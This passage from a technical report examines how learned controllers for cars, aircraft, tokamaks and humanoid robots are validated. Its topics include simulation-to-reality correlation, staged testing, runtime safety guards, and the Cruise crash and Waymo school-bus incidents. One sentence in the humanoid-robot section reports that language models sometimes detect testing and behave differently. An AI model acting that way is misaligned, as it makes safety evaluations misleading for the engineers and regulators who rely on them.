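A handful of failures is not much better. If the car fails in three physical trials and the simulator reproduces two of them, the 95 per cent interval for the share of failures it can reproduce runs from 9 to 99 per cent. The failures that turn up will also tend to be common ones. Suppose the simulator models wet roads well but does not model low sun, and low sun causes a failure once in 10,000 drives. A test with 1,000 pairs has a 90 per cent chance of missing that failure. The measured correlation would then reflect wet roads, and the correction term would not account for low sun.

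Even an excellent simulator, with results that have a correlation of 0.9 with physical results, would remove at most 81 per cent of the physical trials. As a rough guide, the same reduction would still leave about 52 million of the 275 million miles of driving needed to show parity with human drivers on road deaths. Nobody can measure the correlation for deaths, because that would require paired simulated and physical trials in which people die.

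### Why a good ranking is not a safety guarantee

Developers often report a different correlation, between several controllers' overall success rates in simulation and their rates on real robots. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated copies of real scenes from video and tested up to five robot controllers on each of seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.91, and the controllers ranked in almost the same order in simulation as on the real robot. Some of the success rates still differed widely. In a dish-stacking task with a correlation of 0.88 and no ranking errors, one controller succeeded every time on the real robot but 34 per cent of the time in simulation.

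That error is conservative, but simulation also overstated success in the same study. When the task was to clear a table, one controller succeeded in 8 per cent of real attempts and 28 per cent of simulated ones, although the correlation for the task was 0.81. The world model in *DreamFAR* (2026) also tended to overstate the robot's progress, despite a correlation of 0.71. Such errors may not matter for choosing the best controller, but a regulator needs to know the actual success rate.

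A correlation between controllers also cannot replace *ρ* in the Sim2Val formula, because *ρ* is measured across situations for a single controller. If three controllers succeed 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time both in simulation and on the machine, the correlation between controllers is perfect. But each controller might fail on heavy objects in simulation and on shiny ones in reality. The simulator would then predict none of the real failures, so it would save no physical trials, and engineers who used it to look for faults would fix the wrong ones.

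## Moving a controller from the simulator to the machine

Paired trials require running the controller on the machine, and the first run is risky. Engineers reduce the risk by replacing the simulation one part at a time. Each replacement introduces a few new faults, which are easier to trace when everything else has stayed the same.

### Seven stages

The table gives the usual order for a vehicle. Companies draw the boundaries differently, and some stages overlap.

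| Stage | What becomes real | Faults that can first appear | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing physical: the controller's design runs against a simulated machine | Wrong decisions, unstable steering | The controller misses its safety target even here |
| Software in the loop | The finished code | Rounding errors, wrong units, messages in the wrong order | The code and the design give different commands for the same input, and nobody can explain why |
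| Hardware in the loop | The onboard computer and its connections | Computing delay, lost messages, overheating | A command misses its deadline |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole machine, in partly virtual surroundings | Slow actuators, actuator limits, loose steering, vibration | The machine moves outside the range that the simulator predicted |
| Closed site | The surroundings, with dummies in place of people | Sensor noise from glare, rain and dirt; uneven ground | The machine hits a dummy, or fails in a way that no simulation predicted |
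| Supervised operation | Other people, with a supervisor ready to take over | Unexpected human behaviour, early wear, a supervisor who reacts too late | The supervisor has to prevent an injury |
| Wider release | Many machines, places and users, without constant supervision | Long-term wear, poor maintenance, differences between machines | Injuries exceed the target rate, or every machine turns out to share a serious fault |

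The first two stages can look identical for a learned controller, since both run a neural network against a simulation. They differ when engineers have to compress the network to fit the machine's own computer. The stages also apply to other equipment, such as an insulin pump connected to a simulated patient.

Delay shows why a controller can do well at one stage and fail at the next. Suppose a car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, and its controller steers it back at a speed proportional to that distance. If the command takes effect after a delay of *τ* seconds, then

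d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *τ*),

where *k* is the strength of the correction. In a simulator with no delay, a larger *k* always brings the car back sooner, so training will favour strong corrections. With a delay, the car overshoots once *kτ* exceeds about 0.37, and it swings wider and wider once *kτ* exceeds about 1.57. A controller with *k* = 20 per second becomes unstable at a delay of 79 milliseconds, which a camera, a neural network and a steering motor could easily use up between them. The remedy is to measure the delay on the bench, add it to the simulator and train again.

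A hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal this fault only if the simulation runs in real time. If the simulation pauses until the computer finishes, the test won't show that the computer is too slow.

The best rules for halting tests compare the result with a prediction engineers wrote down beforehand. Suppose the simulator predicts that a car will stop in 18 to 22 metres, but on the track it takes 24 metres in all five runs. The car passes because the test dummy is 30 metres away, but the engineers should still halt testing, because the braking model is wrong and every simulated test that relied on it is now in doubt.

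After a fix at a late stage, the software usually has to go back through the earlier stages, because the fix may have broken something else. Repeating those stages is expensive, so the team will be tempted to treat a surprise as a one-off. At Uber, a rule that halted road tests whenever operators met a situation the software wasn't designed to handle, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, could have stopped the programme before the Tempe crash.

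### The X-62A

After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned controllers into a real fighter, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers flew their software on it in early December 2022. Safety pilots were on board and could disengage the AI.

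DARPA skipped its planned tests on smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The choice was defensible because a safety pilot can recover a full-size aircraft from a bad command, but it also put people aboard an aircraft controlled by software that had never flown.

The December flights resembled vehicle-in-the-loop tests, with a real aircraft in real air but simulated opponents and weapons, so there was no opponent to hit. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between DARPA's programme and AFRL's own programme on longer-range combat. Engineers could switch from one controller to another in minutes. AFRL's team could revise a controller using data from a flight and fly the new version within hours, which an official credited to the design of the aircraft's safety trip system.

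DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences, so outsiders cannot tell whether the simulator was too easy or too hard. That matters more for safety than the fact that it was imperfect.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes an officer as saying that the tests began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, then to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from collision, which left a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake. Keeping the aircraft apart therefore had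 to depend mainly on how the team planned the passes and trained the software.

In the simulator, Falco routinely broke the 500-foot minimum separation for training flights. For the X-62A, the team developed ways to train and test the controllers to meet safety requirements, including avoiding collisions and staying within the aircraft's flight limits. At its closest pass, the X-62A was 2,000 feet from the other aircraft, four times the minimum.

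*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the team could find and correct differences from simulation without an accident, but weak evidence about the failure rate. The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Even if one unchanged controller had flown all 21 flights without a failure, a tester could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights.

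### Training under varied conditions

The X-62A's engineers could revise a controller between flights, but it is safer if the controller already tolerates some differences from the simulator. Developers therefore vary the simulated conditions during training, a method usually called domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of conditions *ξ*, such as friction, load and battery voltage, from ranges that the developers have chosen. Many simulators also add new noise to the sensor readings at every step. Training then looks for the controller *π* with the highest average reward,

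*J*(*π*) = E[*R*(*π*, *ξ*)],

where *R* is the total reward in one episode and E is the average over all the conditions drawn. A controller that works only at one friction value will score badly on this average. One that watches how the machine responds, and adjusts, will score well. The developers hope that the real machine will behave like one more draw from the same ranges.

That hope depends on every range including the real value. Suppose a developer varies ten quantities and is 95 per cent sure of each range. If the ten judgements are independent, the chance that all ten ranges include the real values is only about 60 per cent. Wider ranges raise that chance, but they also tend to make the controller more cautious or less precise, because it has to cope with conditions the machine will never meet.

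Varying a simulator's parameters cannot add something the simulator leaves out. If the simulated robot has no power cable, training on any range of friction values will not prepare the controller for a snagged cable. Real conditions also tend to occur together. A cold morning brings ice, stiff grease and a weak battery, and a simulator that draws each condition separately will seldom produce all three at once.

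Training for the best average can also worsen performance in rare cases. Suppose ice appears in two of every 100 episodes. A bolder driving style that gains one point in each of the other 98 episodes and loses 40 in each icy one still raises the total by 18 points. Developers can give icy episodes more weight, but only if they know that ice is the problem. Passing tests drawn from the training ranges shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that those ranges match real conditions.

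### Plasma control in TCV and DIII-D

Fusion research is a useful test of this method because its simulators are detailed and mistakes mostly endanger equipment. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. A vertically stretched plasma is unstable, and if control fails, the plasma can move up or down and damage the vessel within milliseconds.

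In 2022 Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the controller, which learned entirely in a simulator. On the machine, it read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coil circuits, 10,000 times a second. It produced a wide range of plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

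At that rate, each decision has to be ready within 100 microseconds, which limits the size of the neural network. To meet this limit, the developers trained a small network to choose the voltages and a larger one to estimate how well the small one was doing. Only the small network ran on the tokamak.

The follow-up study used the same basic design. Its simulator added noise to the sensors and power supplies, and changed properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance from one episode to the next. Each property stayed constant within an episode, so training did not include a resistance that drifted during a discharge. Tracey and colleagues also point out that a developer can design the reward to keep the controller away from conditions the simulator models badly. This is useful for safety because avoiding a poorly modelled region is often easier than modelling it well. In simulation,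 their changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 per cent, and new experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. For each training episode, they took a starting plasma state based on past experiments and altered it. For their first controllers, the temperature at the plasma's centre ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 electronvolts (roughly 12 to 58 million °C), and the starting coil currents varied by up to 100 amperes in either direction. They based the simulated sensor noise on noise in real measurements. They also modelled the electronics that drive the coils, because their output voltage is not proportional to the command. Even so, each controller worked with only one arrangement of the tokamak's coil wiring, which operators sometimes change between discharges.

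The team removed protection gradually over the tests. The standard control system ran the first part of each discharge, and the learned controller took over near the end, mainly to avoid disturbing other experiments. In the first test, a separate, faster system kept the plasma from drifting up or down. In the next test, the learned controller ran for three seconds, although no training episode had lasted longer than one second. The team switched off the faster system partway through, and the control did not get worse.

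In the same discharge, heating was stronger than in the reference case used for training, and the controller supplied 15 per cent less total coil current. The centre of the plasma stayed on target, but its outer edge moved significantly closer to the vessel wall, so measuring only the centre would not have revealed this fault. Another controller was trained on a plasma that received only short bursts of 2 megawatts of heating. It kept control under a continuous 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors, which disappeared when the heating stopped.

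For a second session, the team changed the training. In the first version, the simulated plasma always cooled during an episode. The new version used measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by up to four, and held them constant throughout the episode. The new controllers handled changes in heating much better. They kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre, from the first discharge and without further tuning.

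The only error that remained large was in the height of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. It was often about 4 centimetres too high or too low. This height depends partly on how electric current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled, and wider variation in temperature could not make up for that.

The detailed error figures come from the last 100 milliseconds under the learned controller in 11 discharges, to exclude transient effects. This is reasonable for measuring steady accuracy, but a safety assessor would also want the largest error just after the handover, when a controller is most likely to meet a state it was not trained on. Subbotin and colleagues sensibly conclude that, in future power plants, the varied training conditions should define normal operation, and anything outside them should trigger the machine's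 protection systems.

### A plasma controller tested only in simulation

The controller in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, November 2026) has so far run only in simulation, on a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international fusion reactor. Every half-second, it adjusts the plasma's current, heating and vertical stretch to reach targets for stored energy and safety factor, a measure of magnetic stability. It brought both within 5 per cent of their targets in 85 of 100 tests. The 5 per cent threshold was a convention for the analysis, not a limit of the reactor.

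To test the controller outside its training conditions, the study replaced the model of how heat escapes from the plasma, changed the density and the share of heating that the plasma absorbs, and ran the same controller without retraining. The typical error rose from about 3 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. This is encouraging, because a controller that had only memorized settings would probably have done much worse.

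But none of these versions models the delays of the heating and magnetic equipment, or the lower-level controllers that would carry out the commands. The simulator lets the applied settings drift away from the commands, but it adds no noise to the measured results. Agreement between the versions therefore provides no evidence about errors these omissions could cause. The DIII-D controllers, by contrast, had to work with real sensors and power supplies.

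In one test, the controller received an energy reading that was 50 megajoules too low, and it added heating until the reading returned to its target of about 270 megajoules. Choi and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that the controller responds to measurements. But the true energy must have been about 318 megajoules, 18 per cent above the target. A controller with a single energy reading cannot distinguish a cool plasma from a faulty sensor, so a real reactor would need a second, independent measurement.

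Most of the 15 failures occurred at high energy targets, usually with the current and heating already at their upper limits. Choi and colleagues suggest that physical tests could start where the equipment has room to adjust and then move towards its limits. These tests would show how much of the simulated performance carries over to the machine.

### Two humanoid robots

Two November 2026 results for humanoid robots measure different things. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Google DeepMind announced that a physical humanoid running its models had sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

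Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes language models controlling a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

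In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports tests in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and describes the project as a proof of concept.

| | Simulated Unitree G1 | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
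| Success rate | 61% | 96% |
| What was real | Only the AI model and its code | Robot, brackets and production lines |
| Tasks | Ten, from chess to laundry | One |
| Trials | 100 | Not disclosed |
| Main measure | Whether the robot completed the task | Whether the robot completed the task |

The factory result is much stronger evidence that a robot can do one useful job. The robot's sensors, motors and hands were real, so delay, noise and friction could all cause failures. But Google did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. A 96 per cent success rate would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99.9 per cent if it came from 25 trials, and about 95 to 97 per cent if it came from 1,000.

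The 96 per cent success rate also applies only to that job. The same Google model closed a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 per cent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Neither success rate measures safety. A robot could put every bracket in the right place and still hit a passing worker with its elbow. The simulated test limits how much water the robot may spill, and its walking task checks that the robot left a package where it was, but the success criteria for the nine other tasks do not mention collisions or grip force. The published figures for the factory trial do not include contacts, falls, emergency stops or how close people came to the robot.

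The difference between 96 and 61 doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap either, because the robots, models and tasks all differ. A physical test of GPT-6.2 Astra comes a little closer to measuring it. The robotics company XDOF had the model control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that it succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts. The tasks were again different, so the lower figure could reflect harder tasks or real hardware.

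The software between a language model and a robot also affects the result. In Anthropic's tests, earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. An assessor therefore has to treat the model and its connecting software as one system, and a change to either may require new tests.

Simulated tests can at least show which parts of that system matter. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, covers a simulated benchmark in which noise and lens obstructions lowered the scores of all four language models tested. In another experiment, when the testers stopped telling one model how far each movement had missed its aim, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent and its average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Even with that feedback,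 the model made only about one planning decision every two minutes, so a physical robot would need something much faster to stop its arm when a child runs past.

Language models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. This weakens the evidence simulations provide about them, because a model that handles a knife carefully in a simulated kitchen may be less careful in a real one.

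A physical trial that counted unwanted contacts and measured their force would provide more direct evidence about safety. XDOF partly did this by having people label the collisions in its tests, as well as the failed grasps. Testers could also move a padded dummy into the robot's path at random moments and record how often the robot stops in time. They could run the same encounters in simulation and compare the results to see whether the simulator predicts the dangerous ones.

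## Limits, monitoring and stopping during operation

When a developer releases a physical system, the safety evidence covers one version of the software in the conditions that testers tried. Both the software and the conditions can change afterwards. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and within weeks some of the cars were driving past stopped school buses. The update introduced this fault, so earlier driving could not have exposed it.

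Developers also release systems before they can rule out the rarest failures, and use the failure-free operation of a few copies to justify deploying more. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that 10,000 hours of testing without a failure may be enough to justify 100,000 hours of use in the first year. This requires strong grounds at the start for believing that the system has no dangerous faults, and they doubt that anyone can supply such grounds for learned software. It also requires someone to keep recording how the system performs after release.

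### Trusting the controller or guarding it

Engineers can try to make a learned controller trustworthy through training, testing and analysis. They can also surround it with a runtime guard, a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards because conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of every critical component, and nobody has that for a large neural network. If the guard is a short, conventionally written program that can overrule the network, the safety case can depend mainly on the guard.

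Guards work best when they can measure the hazard without machine learning. An ordinary navigation system can check that a drone stays inside its geofence. An insulin pump can count its doses and stop at a limit. Designers can sometimes change the task to suit the guard, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track so that it does not have to detect cyclists. A city car is much harder to guard because the guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes a neural network.

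This weakness is the starting point of the best argument for improving the controller itself. A guard without machine learning has only crude information about the road, so it tends to act late and brake hard. A controller with better perception can identify trouble earlier, when easing off the accelerator is enough. Simple guards also miss whole types of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions. And a collision guard won't intervene when a car drives dangerously but isn't about to hit anything, such as when it passes a stopped school bus on an empty road.

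Waymo's low rate of injury claims, even compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, supports this case. But that record cannot rule out rare catastrophic errors, and analysis of the network cannot yet rule them out either. Researchers can prove for some networks that small changes to an image will not change the output, but these proofs do not yet scale to a self-driving car's object detector. Such a proof also would not show that the output is correct, because a network can give the same wrong output for every version of the image.

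For cars, it makes sense to combine the two approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an arrangement from nuclear power, where a limitation system steps in before the plant needs an emergency shutdown. In their driving example, the main controller classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple guard would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception could change lanes earlier. Nobody has to prove the middle layer is highly reliable, because it is meant to make the guard's abrupt interventions rare enough to tolerate.

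### How a guard checks a command

A guard needs a safe set, which is the set of states from which a backup action can still prevent harm. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup is braking, and the safe set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can stop in time. At speed *v*, with a delay *τ* before the brakes act and a deceleration *b*, the car needs a distance of

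*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

A machine moving at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, travels 3 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking, for a total stopping distance of 13 metres.

Let *h* be the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance. It measures how much room the car has to spare, and the car is in the safe set as long as *h* is not negative. Each time the learned controller proposes a command, the guard predicts the state *x* that the car would reach one step later and calculates *h* for that state. It then applies a test called a barrier condition:

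*h*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(*x*ₜ), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1.

If the command satisfies the condition, the guard passes it to the brakes and steering. Otherwise, the guard discards it and switches to the backup. This keeps *h* at zero or above, provided it starts there and the predictions are right.

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the car may use up its spare room. If *γ* is 1, the guard intervenes only when the next step would take the car out of the safe set. If *γ* is 0.2, each step may use at most a fifth of the remaining room. At this setting, suppose the guard checks ten commands a second and the controller commands the car to hold its speed, which uses up 1 metre per step. At 20 metres from the obstacle, the car has 7 metres to spare and may use 1.4, so the guard allows the command. At 17 metres, it has 4 to spare and may use only 0.8, so the guard rejects the command. Many guards then apply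 the mildest correction that satisfies the condition and keep full braking for emergencies.

Engineers also have to verify that the backup works from every state in the safe set. They may be able to check the program thoroughly if it is short enough, but they need physical evidence for its assumptions about the road. On a slippery surface that allows braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 20 metres to stop, so a guard that assumes 5 metres per second squared would start braking nearly 7 metres too late.

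### Late detections, missed detections and false alarms

The guard's calculation is only reliable if it receives the obstacle's correct position in time. Suppose a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead, which leaves the car 2 metres to spare. If the perception software takes half a second too long to detect her, the car is only 10 metres away when the guard receives her position. The car travels another 3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 7 metres for braking. It hits her at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 7), or about 5.5 metres per second (20 km/h). If the software never detects her, the guard calculates *h* for an empty road and passes every command. Both failures can happen even if the guard's own code has no bugs.

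Giving the guard its own sensors helps if they fail in different situations from the main ones, although nobody can show that the two sets fail independently. The guard can also treat every solid object as an obstacle without trying to identify it. This catches more real hazards but causes more false alarms, which can also hurt people. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 cars because they sometimes braked unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly behind. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began with three reports of rear-end collisions. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Uber had added its one-second block on braking to avoid the same problem.

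Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions. In city traffic, one guard could use a forward radar to trigger emergency braking, while on a motorway another could use a camera with a longer range and reduce the car's speed. This should give fewer false alarms, but the car then needs a component that recognizes which conditions it is in, and engineers must verify that component too.

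### When stopping is dangerous

A guard's backup is a kind of fallback, which is what a system does to reach a lower-risk condition when it cannot continue normally. The simplest fallback is an emergency stop that cuts the power. This suits a circular saw. Stopping an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot safely go without insulin for long.

A humanoid robot that balances on two legs will fall over if someone cuts its power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, the top of its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. The robot could kneel before switching off, but kneeling requires a working balance controller, which may be what has failed. So people also need to stay out of the area where it could fall.

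The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so its requirements could still change. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Companies are therefore trying out humanoids in factories before a dedicated standard exists. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. A second part will deal with fitting the robots into particular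 workplaces.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

The woman stepped into a crosswalk on the far side of a junction 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car kept accelerating as she crossed its lane because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path, and a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one.

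The impact sent her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car could have avoided her by braking at that moment, but it sent the braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A guard that reacted as soon as she entered the lane, with the same delay and braking as in the stopping example, would have reduced the impact speed to about 12 mph, assuming she was stationary. To reduce it further, a car would have to brake harder, or slow down when it detects a person stranded in the next lane. Simple guards lack the prediction needed to recognize that danger.

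The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later because its software had classified the crash as a side collision and chosen to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

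The car industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco had criticized robotaxis for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

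The software had braked because the unidentified object in front might be a person, but it did not apply the same caution before moving again. A simple guard could have prevented the dragging by keeping the car still after the collision until someone had checked around and under it. Koopman likewise recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 units, says a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

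### Incident reports, withdrawal and replay

To learn from a crash, a company has to find out what happened. Cruise's remote staff saw video almost at once, but the company initially classified the collision as minor. A message that clearly described the dragging did not reach the crisis team until 3:45 the next morning. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers may have to treat data logging as a critical function, because investigators depend on it after a failure.

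Cruise then kept its cars on the road, and its chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. A company can avoid improvising such a decision by writing down, before release, what would make it withdraw its cars. For example, it could decide to stop the fleet if a car's own fallback injures someone, however rare the circumstances seem. The rule needs to state who has the authority to stop the fleet and what evidence will allow it to restart.

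An operator can also withdraw a system partially, by narrowing its operating domain. In 2026 Waymo found that its software might let a car drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed.

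Simulation helps engineers estimate how often an incident could recur. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating comparable situations. It concluded that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. The estimate is too uncertain to support a precise safety claim, but it shows that the company could not dismiss the crash as a freak event.

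A replay should start with the old software. If the old software does not repeat its failure in the reconstructed scene, the reconstruction is missing something important, and a pass by the new software is weak evidence that the fix works. Engineers can then change speeds, positions and timing to check that the fix works beyond the original case. They also need to run the new software on the tests that the old software passed.

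### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after this change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so tests that covered only the new predictions could have missed it.

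Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring recorded the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and on 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

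Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a 20 November letter from the city's school district, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove on. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

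On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems. It listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault, so monitoring has to count dangerous behaviour as well as injuries. That month the district also lent Waymo a car park for physical tests. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers.

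The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. The fix may have worked as designed, since the car stopped. But the remote assistant was also part of the system, and a test of the software alone would not have exposed the assistant's mistake. The incident also shows the limits of Koopman's advice to wait for remote assistance, since the assistant can be wrong.

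On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the roughly two months before it and the fleet's mileage was growing. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

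Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. If Waymo's statement is complete and its cars still encounter school buses as often, the later changes have made a large difference. However, a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, so a regulator would also want the cars' own logs of every encounter with a stopped school bus.

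A gradual release can limit the harm from such a fault but may not reveal the fault. Suppose Waymo had installed the August release on a tenth of its Austin cars for two weeks of the school term. At the district's rate of 1.5 violations a week for the whole fleet, those cars would have committed an average of 0.3 violations, with a 74 per cent chance of none. Simulated and track tests can stage hundreds of encounters with stopped buses before an update reaches the road, if the testers have anticipated that situation.

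## Certification and regulation

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and intervenes when something goes wrong, so no federal regulator had to approve Waymo's August 2025 update before the cars used it. Europe, China and Japan require manufacturers to get approval from an authority first. In June 2026, countries from both groups agreed on common rules for self-driving vehicles. These rules let manufacturers rely heavily on simulation if they can show that their simulators are credible.

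### What a certifier does with the evidence

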